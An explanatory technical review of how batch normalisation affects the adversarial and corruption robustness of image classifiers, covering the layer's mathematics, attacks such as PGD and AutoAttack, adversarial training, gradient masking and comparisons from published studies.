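# Batch normalisation and adversarial robustness in deep networks

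## Batch normalisation, adversarial attacks and how robustness is measured

Batch normalisation (BN) is a layer in a neural network that recentres and rescales the numbers passing through it, using averages over the current batch of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to make training faster, and it soon became standard in image classifiers. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, reported that such changes fool networks trained with BN more easily than networks trained without it. Later studies disagree about the cause, and in some training setups the effect shrinks or reverses. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the layer computes and how researchers attack a network.

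### What the layer computes

An image network turns a picture into a stack of grids of numbers. Each grid is a *channel*, which responds to one learned pattern, and the numbers in it are *activations*. At each training step, the network classifies a *mini-batch* of, say, 32 or 128 images, and a *loss* function measures how wrong its answers are. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss.

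BN works on one channel at a time. Suppose the mini-batch supplies *m* activations $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for that channel. The layer computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\hat{x}_i+\beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the *batch statistics*, the mean and variance of the current mini-batch, and *c* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The normalised value $\hat{x}_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. The layer then scales it by $\gamma$ and shifts it by $\beta$. Training adjusts these *affine parameters* along with the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added them so that the layer would not restrict what the network can represent. If $\gamma$ equals the standard deviation and $\beta$ equals the mean, the layer undoes its own normalisation.

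For example, a batch with activations 3, 9, 11 and 17 has a mean of 10. The deviations are −7, −1, 1 and 7, so the variance is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25 and the standard deviation is 5. Ignoring *c*, the normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If $\gamma$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 1, the layer outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

If only the last activation changes, from 17 to 37, the mean rises to 15 and the standard deviation to about 13. The first activation is still 3, but it now normalises to −0.92 instead of −1.4. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch.

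In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the layer computes each channel's mean and variance over every grid position in every image in the batch. With a batch of 32 images and a 28 by 28 grid, each channel has 25,088 values, which share one mean, one variance, one $\gamma$ and one $\beta$.

### Training mode and inference mode

That dependence on neighbours is undesirable once training is over, because a classifier's answer about one image should not change with the company it keeps. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore replaced the batch statistics at inference with fixed estimates for the whole training set. In practice most implementations keep *running statistics*, moving averages of the batch mean and variance that accumulate during training. Writing these as $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r^2$, the layer at inference is

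$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+c}}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+c}}\right).$$

Everything except *x* is now a constant, so this is a fixed affine map. Suppose the channel above finished training with a running mean of 8 and a running standard deviation of 4. The layer becomes *y* = 0.5*x* − 3, and an activation of 3 always gives −1.5, whatever else is in the batch. Wu and He (2018) point out in *Group Normalization* that a BN network performs no normalisation at test time. Someone attacking a trained network faces this affine map, and its slope multiplies any change that reaches the layer.

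The two modes can also give different outputs when the test data differ from the training data, because the running statistics are constants that describe the training data.

### Faster training, and the dispute over why

Ioffe and Szegedy tested BN by training Inception, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The original network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach its best accuracy of 72.2%. Adding only BN reduced this to 13.3 million, about 2.3 times fewer. A third version needed 2.1 million, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps. But that version also had a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) five times higher, no dropout, weaker weight penalties and several other changes.

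BN did make the other changes possible, though. The same fivefold increase in learning rate sent the original network's parameters to infinity. With BN, a rate 30 times the original gave the best final accuracy, 74.8%. This is partly because multiplying all the weights feeding a BN layer by a constant *a* scales the mean and standard deviation by the same factor. The output therefore stays the same, but the gradient with respect to those weights is divided by *a*. As the weights grow, they receive smaller updates, which damps the runaway growth that a high learning rate would otherwise cause.

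BN also makes deeper networks trainable. Galloway and colleagues trained networks of the VGG family on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Without BN, the deepest network that would train under a standard initialisation had 13 layers, and even that failed for one random seed in ten. With BN, they trained versions with 16 and 19 layers. However, in fully connected networks without skip connections, stacking BN layers itself limits the trainable depth, to roughly 40 layers in their setting.

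Ioffe and Szegedy's own explanation was *internal covariate shift*. Each layer's inputs change as earlier layers train, so the layer must keep adapting to them. Fixing the mean and variance of these inputs should make them more stable. In support, they tracked one typical activation in a small digit classifier and found that its distribution was much steadier with BN.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by reintroducing the shift. They added random noise after each BN layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every step, so that the next layer's inputs were less stable than in a network without BN. The noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary BN and clearly better than one without BN. Adding the same amount of noise to the network without BN prevented it from training.

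Mean and variance may be the wrong measure of shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes once the layers before it have updated. By that measure, BN networks often had more shift than networks without BN. In a 25-layer linear network, the plain version had almost no shift, while the BN version's gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated. The BN version still trained far better.

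They argue instead that BN makes the loss surface smoother. A training step follows the gradient at the current weights, and that gradient is only useful if it still points in roughly the right direction after the step. Early in training, they found that gradients in the BN network were more predictive in this sense by close to two orders of magnitude, which would explain why large steps are safe. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) presents the smoothing as conditional: BN considerably reduces the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's input in certain situations, for instance when $\gamma$ is smaller than the batch standard deviation.

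The covariate-shift explanation looks hard to defend after the noise experiment. The smoothing explanation has held up better, but it can't fully explain what is special about BN, because Santurkar and colleagues got similar smoothing and training speed from other normalisers. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers a third explanation, that BN separates the length of a weight vector from its direction so that training can adjust each separately.

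Santurkar and colleagues measured how the loss responds to changes in the network's weights. An attacker changes the pixels instead, and a loss that varies smoothly with the weights can still vary steeply with the pixels, so a smoother loss in their sense does not imply a more robust network.

### Other normalisation layers, and none

Several normalisation methods use the same formula as BN and differ only in which activations they average over. Wu and He compared four of them in ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier, on ImageNet with 32 images per processor.

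| Layer | Averages over | One mean and variance for each | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | images, height, width | channel | 23.6% |
| Layer normalisation | channels, height, width | image | 25.3% |
| Instance normalisation | height, width | channel of each image | 28.4% |
| Group normalisation | height, width, channels in one group | group of channels in each image | 24.1% |

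Group normalisation with a single group is layer normalisation, and with one channel per group it is instance normalisation. Only BN averages across images. BN therefore keeps moving averages for evaluation, as *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) notes, while the other three layers compute the same thing in training and at inference. Averaging across images also makes BN sensitive to batch size. When Wu and He cut the batch to two images per processor, BN's error rose to 34.7%, while group normalisation's stayed at 24.1%. The other three layers are useful controls in robustness studies because they normalise without depending on the batch.

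The other obvious control is an *unnormalised network*, but many modern classifiers are hard to train without normalisation. They are *residual networks*, in which each block adds a correction to its own input. Without normalisation and with ordinary starting weights, the variance of the activations roughly doubles at every block, so fifty blocks multiply it by about 2⁵⁰. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) solved this by shrinking the starting weights inside the blocks according to the network's depth, starting each block's last layer at zero, and adding a few scalar multipliers and biases. With 100 two-layer blocks, for example, the first layer's weights in each block start at a tenth of their usual size. At the same learning rate, Fixup networks matched BN networks after one pass through the training data, at depths of up to 10,000 layers.

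Replacing BN with Fixup removes both the normalisation and the noise that the random make-up of each batch adds to the network's activations. This noise discourages overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues needed extra regularisation to match BN's final accuracy on clean images.

### Perturbations and budgets

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. Let *x* be an image that the network classifies correctly as *y*. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that the network's answer for $x+\delta$ is no longer *y*, the result is still a valid image, and

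$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, and it can only be interpreted together with the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the L-infinity norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel may move by up to $\epsilon$. Under the L2 norm, it is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels by a large amount if the others change little. The value of $\epsilon$ also depends on the pixel scale. A common L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is about 0.031 when pixels are scaled to between 0 and 1.

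### Attacking a network

The workhorse is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in order to lower the loss. PGD holds the weights still, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and climbs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of the L-infinity version as

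$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where *L* is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
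4. Clip any pixel value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that takes 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. A pixel value of 100 that is pushed upwards at every step reaches 108 after four steps, and the projection then keeps it there. The older *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

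*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. *Clean accuracy* is the same share on unmodified images. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. All three attacks had the same budget, but the stronger ones found more of the perturbations that fool the network. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

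The experiments of Galloway and colleagues contain a neat example. They set their L2 budget at $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the number of pixel values and $\epsilon$ their L-infinity budget, and an L2 budget of that size takes in every perturbation that the L-infinity budget allows. Yet their 8-layer VGG network without BN scored 52.9% on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity attack and 65.6% under the L2 attack. With the budgets as stated, its true L2 figure can't be higher than 52.9%, so the L2 attack must have missed perturbations that existed. (They did say that they were not attempting a formal security evaluation.)

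The *Carlini–Wagner attack*, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turns the problem round. PGD fixes the budget and maximises the loss; Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In its L2 form it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\left(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\right),$$

where *x′* is the altered image, *t* is the wrong class that the attacker wants and the $Z_i$ are the *logits*, the network's raw scores for each class before it converts them to probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as class *t* overtakes its rivals, and $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the attack aims for. The constant *c* (no relation to the one in BN) balances the two terms, and as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains, the attack looks for the smallest *c* that still produces the target class. Confusingly,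 papers also write "CW" for ordinary PGD with a loss based on logit differences, which is what Mądry and colleagues ran.

The choice of loss can affect how robust a network appears. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that vanishes as the network's confidence in the right class approaches 100%. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the network's decisions, but the computed gradient can round to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing its logits by a constant let PGD measure its robustness much more accurately. Two networks with different normalisation layers may well differ in the scale of their logits, and a cross-entropy attack could then overestimate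 the robustness of the one with larger logits.

Croce and Hein's remedy was *AutoAttack*, a fixed battery of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other divides one difference of logits by another so that any rescaling cancels out. The third, FAB, is a different gradient attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times. They ran the battery on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically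 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

All of these except Square Attack need the network's weights. In a *transfer attack*, which doesn't need them, the attacker trains a substitute network, computes perturbations on it, and applies them to the target. This often works, even across different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% on a commercial classifier from Amazon and 88.94% on one from Google, after 800 queries to each. Transfer attacks are much weaker against a network trained to resist attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against direct 7-step PGD, 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained on clean images.

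### Training against attacks

*Standard training* minimises the loss on clean images. *Adversarial training* minimises the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The trainer minimises the highest loss that the attacker can cause, which is the inner maximum. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. At every training step, they attack each image in the mini-batch and then update the weights on the attacked versions. To justify this, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is evidence that other gradient methods would rarely find a much worse perturbation than PGD does, though it can't rule one out.

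Their recipe is *pure adversarial training*, which uses only attacked images. *Mixed adversarial training* uses clean and attacked images together, which in a BN network also changes what the batch statistics describe. Both methods require much more computation, since a 7-step attack adds seven gradient computations to every weight update. They also reduce accuracy on clean images. The same wide CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy under standard training and 87.3% under adversarial training.

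### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because the network is robust, or because the gradient is not useful for finding adversarial examples, which is called *gradient masking*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some had missing or incorrect gradients because of non-differentiable operations or numerical error. Others had random gradients, or gradients that exploded or vanished over a very long computation. New attacks that worked around these problems broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. They judged Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training to be free of gradient masking.

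Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for robustness evaluations. A one-step attack should never outperform an iterative one, and an attack without gradients should never outperform one that uses them. Random sampling within the budget should not find adversarial images that PGD missed. Raising the budget should raise the attack's success rate, and an unlimited budget should raise it to 100%, since the attacker could then replace the whole image. A network that fails any of these checks probably has lower robust accuracy than reported.

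Gradient masking can bias comparisons between networks with and without BN. If PGD fools a BN network more often than the same network without BN, the BN network may be more fragile, or the other network's gradients may be harder to follow. Transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks help to distinguish these explanations because neither relies on the target's gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still ranks gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. In that case, plotting the loss around an image was enough to reveal the masking, because the surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent had little chance of working.

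## Networks trained with and without batch normalisation under attack

Most of the evidence on BN under standard training comes from two studies. The first is by Galloway and colleagues (2019), and the second, *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2021), adds more architectures and a second attack loss. Both compare pairs of networks, one with BN and one without, and attack each network using its own gradients. The BN network almost always scores higher on clean images and lower on attacked ones, but the gap ranges from about 1 percentage point to more than 40, and it reverses under some kinds of random damage.

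### The two designs

Galloway and colleagues chose VGG networks because the designers of VGG developed it without BN, so adding the layer changes only one thing. Researchers tuned residual networks with BN in place, and removing it may disrupt other choices that depend on it. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, Galloway and colleagues trained an 8-layer VGG with and without BN for 50 passes through the data, using the same learning rate and batch size and five random seeds for each version. On CIFAR-10, they trained the same pair for 150 passes.

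The CIFAR-10 experiments also included a pair of residual networks, a standard 28-layer WideResNet and one that used Fixup in place of BN. The Fixup version is not entirely free of normalisation, since it keeps one BN layer just before the classification layer. The ImageNet experiments used pretrained VGGs from torchvision, a public model library that offers each depth with and without BN.

Their main attack was PGD with 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget, starting from the image itself and climbing the cross-entropy loss.

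Benz and colleagues tested nine pairs of VGGs and ResNets on the same three datasets. They also used 20-step PGD under L-infinity and L2 budgets, then repeated both attacks with a loss based on logit differences, which they label "CW". They give one figure per network, with no error bars. Their ImageNet VGGs also came from torchvision, so the two studies very probably attacked the same trained weights, and their agreement on those networks is not a replication.

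### Budgets on a common scale

Both studies use small budgets, though Galloway and colleagues' units make it hard to see how small theirs are. They rescaled the images first, so a budget of 0.03 is measured on the rescaled pixel range. Dividing by the width of that range and multiplying by 255 gives the budget in *levels*, the whole-number steps from 0 to 255 in which an ordinary image file stores brightness. For CIFAR-10, where the rescaled range is 4 wide, the budget is 0.03 / 4 × 255 = 1.9 levels.

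| L-infinity budget | As stated | Pixel range | In levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues, SVHN | 0.03 | −1 to 1 | 3.8 |
| Galloway and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | −2 to 2 | 1.9 |
| Galloway and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.01 | −2 to 2 | 0.6 |
| Benz and colleagues, all datasets | 1/255 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Usual for CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8 |

The SVHN figure is an upper limit. Galloway and colleagues describe their images as having unit variance, but values between −1 and 1 can only have a variance of 1 if every pixel is either −1 or 1, which never happens in photographs. If the variance was 1, the range was wider than 2 and the budget was under 3.8 levels.

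The ImageNet budget is less than one level. A file that stores whole levels can't hold a change that small, so only someone who can feed decimal pixel values straight into the network can carry out this attack. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) trains with a budget of 8 levels and tests with AutoAttack, as is usual for CIFAR-10.

The L2 budgets are also small. Benz and colleagues use 0.25 with pixels between 0 and 1. On that scale, Galloway and colleagues' budget is about 0.42 for CIFAR-10 and at most 0.83 for SVHN. For comparison, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested public networks that had been adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet.

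### L-infinity attacks

The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without BN and then with it. In the ImageNet row from Galloway and colleagues, an answer is correct if the true class is among the network's top five guesses. In all other rows, only the first guess counts.

| Study | Dataset and network | Levels | Clean | Under PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | SVHN, VGG8 | 3.8 | 92.6 / 94.5 | 27.1 / 10 | 17 |
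| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 1.9 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 52.9 / 35.7 | 17 |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet (Fixup / BN) | 1.9 | 94.6 / 95.9 | 20.3 / 14.9 | 5 |
| Galloway and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG16 (top five) | 0.6 | 90.4 / 91.5 | 32.8 / 22.0 | 11 |
| Benz and colleagues | SVHN, VGG11 | 1 | 95.4 / 96.3 | 83.2 / 77.5 | 6 |
| Benz and colleagues | SVHN, VGG16 | 1 | 95.8 / 96.4 | 82.8 / 80.2 | 3 |
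| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 1 | 90.1 / 92.5 | 70.5 / 63.9 | 7 |
| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 1 | 91.9 / 93.7 | 63.2 / 56.1 | 7 |
| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1 | 92.2 / 95.6 | 49.3 / 36.4 | 13 |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG16 | 1 | 71.6 / 73.4 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 1 |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet50 | 1 | 71.6 / 76.5 | 2.2 / 0.5 | 2 |

BN lowers robust accuracy in every row, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret because it depends on the attack budget. The BN network is slightly more accurate on clean images, and both networks score zero at a large enough budget, so any lead for the network without BN must grow and then shrink in between. On SVHN, the gap is 17 points for perturbations of up to 3.8 levels and 3 to 6 points at 1 level. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 1 level is enough to make the networks misclassify almost every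 image, so the gap is only one or two points, although VGG16 without BN still classifies about three times as many attacked images correctly as VGG16 with BN.

The CIFAR-10 result also holds on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, where Galloway and colleagues found a gap of 15 points for the VGG8 pair. All four of their ImageNet VGG pairs showed a gap too, of 8.5 to 11.0 points in top-5 accuracy and 2.4 to 4.2 points in top-1 accuracy.

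Their widest gap came from a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. BN on a single hidden layer left clean accuracy at about 98% but cut accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9%. So BN can reduce robustness without improving clean accuracy.

Still, architecture can matter more than BN. Under the same ImageNet attack, a DenseNet121 with BN kept 34.8% top-five accuracy, more than VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19 without BN (29.2%, 32.8% and 34.2%). On CIFAR-10, the VGG8 with BN was more robust than the WideResNet with Fixup (35.7% against 20.3%).

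None of these networks would resist a normal attack. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) reports accuracies between 0% and 0.2% for a standard 9-layer ResNet with BN under PGD at a budget of 0.03, which is nearly 8 levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. Networks without BN would probably also end up close to zero, since their accuracy on ImageNet falls to about 2% at a budget of one level. By contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy at 8 levels. Removing BN is therefore no defence, because the smallest successful perturbations become only somewhat larger and remain invisible.

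### L2 attacks

Benz and colleagues found a difference in the same direction under L2 attacks. The table lists robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, first without BN and then with it.

| Dataset and network | PGD, cross-entropy loss | PGD, logit-difference loss |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 63.9 / 51.2 | 64.6 / 51.1 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 62.2 / 52.9 | 63.0 / 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 51.3 / 39.3 | 51.8 / 39.0 |
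| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.0 / 28.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 29.2 / 9.2 | 17.1 / 8.7 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 15.6 / 6.0 | 16.7 / 6.8 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 16.5 / 6.9 | 17.5 / 7.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 30.4 / 16.8 | 30.4 / 17.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 28.0 / 19.5 | 28.3 / 20.2 |

The BN network is less robust in all 36 comparisons (nine pairs of networks, two norms and two losses). Each network was trained only once, so any single figure could be off by a few points. Chance is unlikely to explain such a one-sided result, though the 36 comparisons are far from independent.

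The ImageNet networks do much better under the L2 attack than under the L-infinity attack because the L2 budget is much tighter for them. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 pixel values, and changing each by one level gives a perturbation of L2 size about 1.5, six times the budget. For a 32 by 32 image, the same change has an L2 size of 0.22, just inside the budget. The L2 attack on SVHN and CIFAR-10 can therefore use every perturbation available to the L-infinity attack, as well as others, and as expected it leaves lower accuracies.

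Galloway and colleagues' L2 results are mixed. On SVHN, BN cut accuracy from 22.0% to 1.6%, the most lopsided result in either study. On CIFAR-10, the VGG8 pair scored 65.6% and 59.7%, but this attack missed perturbations within its own budget, so the 6-point gap is weak evidence. The WideResNet pair scored 9.4% with Fixup and 8.3% with BN, a difference of 1.1 ± 0.4 points.

### Gaussian noise

Galloway and colleagues also added random noise to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/4 on the rescaled axis. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet its standard deviation is about 32 levels, so it is far larger than the adversarial perturbations and easy to see, but it is not designed to exploit the network's weaknesses.

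BN again did harm on the smaller images, lowering accuracy on noisy images from 83.6% to 78.1% on SVHN, from 79% to 73% for the VGG8 on CIFAR-10, and from 69% to 58% for the WideResNet.

The results differed on ImageNet, where BN changed top-five accuracy on noisy images from 49.2% to 50.0% for VGG-11, from 52.6% to 52.1% for VGG-13, from 60.7% to 65.4% for VGG-16 and from 64.9% to 68.8% for VGG-19. The two deeper networks gained 4 to 5 points, well above the gain of about one point that BN gives on clean images. Under PGD, these same networks had lost around 10 points.

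This test used a single noise level, which may matter. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, trained small convolutional networks with and without BN on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and raised the noise step by step. The BN networks often stayed accurate at very low noise, then dropped sharply once the variance passed a moderate threshold. The networks without BN declined more gradually. If accuracy curves on ImageNet cross similarly, a test at one noise level could favour either network. This is only a guess, since small networks on simple images may be a poor guide to VGG-19.

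### Common corruptions

CIFAR-10-C is a benchmark of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Galloway and colleagues tested three pairs of networks on it. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the network with BN was in each pair, averaged over the severities.

| Corruption | VGG8 | VGG13 | WideResNet |
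|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 9.2 | 20.9 | 12.1 |
| Impulse noise | 7.5 | 13.6 | 10.7 |
| Shot noise | 5.6 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Speckle noise | 4.5 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| All 19 corruptions | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The BN network did worse on all four kinds of noise at every severity. (The VGG13 figures need some caution, because that BN network also trained with a higher learning rate than its partner.)

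The average over all 19 is much smaller because BN made little difference to most of the others and helped with some. For the VGG8 pair, BN lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on images with altered contrast and by about 2 on JPEG compression, and most of the other differences were within the margin of error. For the WideResNet pair in the same study, BN instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points on contrast, as well as by 2.8 on snow and 2.3 on spatter.

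Benz and colleagues saw a similar split with VGG16. Networks without batch normalisation were more robust to noise, while those with it were more robust to fog and contrast changes. Calling BN networks "less robust" is therefore too broad. They are more sensitive to fine-grained noise and adversarial perturbations, but they can be more robust to changes that affect a whole image smoothly.

Some of the accuracy loss on corrupted images also comes from the running statistics, which describe clean training images, rather than from what the network has learned. In their corruption study, Benz, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics from just 32 corrupted images, without retraining. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 78.4% to 86.8% for a WideResNet like the one above and from 72.9% to 81.0% for a VGG-19. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 45.5% for a VGG-19 with BN.

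Those gains are several times larger than the roughly 2 points that networks lose on average with BN in the tests of Galloway and colleagues. The gains were measured without a BN-free network for comparison, but a BN network with fresh statistics seems likely to match or beat its BN-free counterpart on average. Refreshing the statistics requires a supply of images with the same corruption, which is realistic for a car driving through fog.

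### Transfer attacks

Noise and PGD gave conflicting results on ImageNet, so Galloway and colleagues tested whether gradient masking had distorted the PGD results. They used transfer attacks among the torchvision VGGs, computing perturbations on a VGG-11 and applying them to the other networks using 2,048 validation images. Each perturbation was computed in 10 steps of 0.005, which can move a pixel by at most 3.2 levels.

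Adversarial examples made on a network with batch normalisation and tested on an unnormalised one left top-1 accuracy 10.5 to 16.4 percentage points higher than examples transferred in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that gradient masking was not a factor, because the unnormalised networks still appeared more robust when the attack did not use their gradients.

However, that comparison changes both the source and the target, so unnormalised networks may be harder to fool, or attacks computed on BN networks may be less effective. The paper's full results can separate these two explanations. The table shows the accuracy left after attacks computed on a VGG-11.

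| Source | VGG-13, no BN | VGG-13, BN | VGG-16, no BN | VGG-16, BN | VGG-19, no BN | VGG-19, BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, no BN | 37.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 53.8 |
| VGG-11, BN | 58.2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 58.7 |

Under attack, BN targets are 5 to 6 points more accurate than unnormalised targets when the source has no BN, but 6 to 13 points less accurate when it does. Averaged over the two sources, BN lowers the target's accuracy by 4 points at 13 layers, 1 point at 16 layers and nothing at 19. The BN versions of the two deeper networks start nearly 2 points higher on clean images, so their drop is a little larger than these averages suggest. The source matters much more than the target, since at every depth attacks from the BN source leave accuracy about 11 points higher on average than attacks from the unnormalised source. The unnormalised source produces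 the stronger attack even against a BN target.

Benz and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in 2021. They computed attacks on networks with and without BN and applied them to a range of standard architectures. With a basic iterative attack on ImageNet, perturbations from a ResNet50 with BN succeeded 74.2% of the time on average, while those from one without BN succeeded 90.3% of the time. Against Inception-v3, the least similar of the targets, removing BN from the source raised the rate from 34.2% to 72.1%. The increase was smaller with VGG19 as the source, from 51.3% to 64.5%. On CIFAR-10, removing BN from a ResNet18 source raised the average from 71.4% to 89.6%. Three refined versions of the attack also succeeded more often when the source had no BN.

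The transfer results of Galloway and colleagues mostly show that BN networks are poor sources of transferable attacks. The results are weak evidence for the disputed claim that BN networks are more fragile as targets.

### Could gradient masking explain the gap?

Gradient masking could explain the gap only if PGD were missing perturbations that fool the networks without BN. The transfer results count against this, though for a different reason from the one Galloway and colleagues gave. An attack that follows misleading gradients should produce perturbations that don't fool other networks. The perturbations generated on the unnormalised networks transferred best, so those networks' gradients must carry real information about what fools a classifier.

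Direct attacks also work well on unnormalised networks once the budget grows. When images were crafted against the same network they were tested on, the attack that Galloway and colleagues used for transfer reduced accuracy to 1.2% for the VGG-11 without BN and 0.3% for its BN counterpart. If gradients were masked, the networks would normally still classify more of these images correctly. Random noise, which uses no gradients, also hurt the BN networks more than the unnormalised ones on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

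If anything, masking seems to affect the networks *with* BN. In the supplement by Benz and colleagues, the one-step attack FGSM at 4 levels reverses the usual result on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Without BN | With BN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 32.5% | 40.9% |
| VGG16 | 23.3% | 51.3% |
| ResNet50 | 28.2% | 38.1% |

Testing only with FGSM gives the false impression that BN makes networks more robust. FGSM takes a single large step, which works only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction along the way. Benz and colleagues compared gradients before and after adding a little random noise to an image, and found that their directions were less similar in BN networks. PGD suffers less from this problem because it takes many small steps. Any error that remains with PGD would make the BN networks look too robust, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

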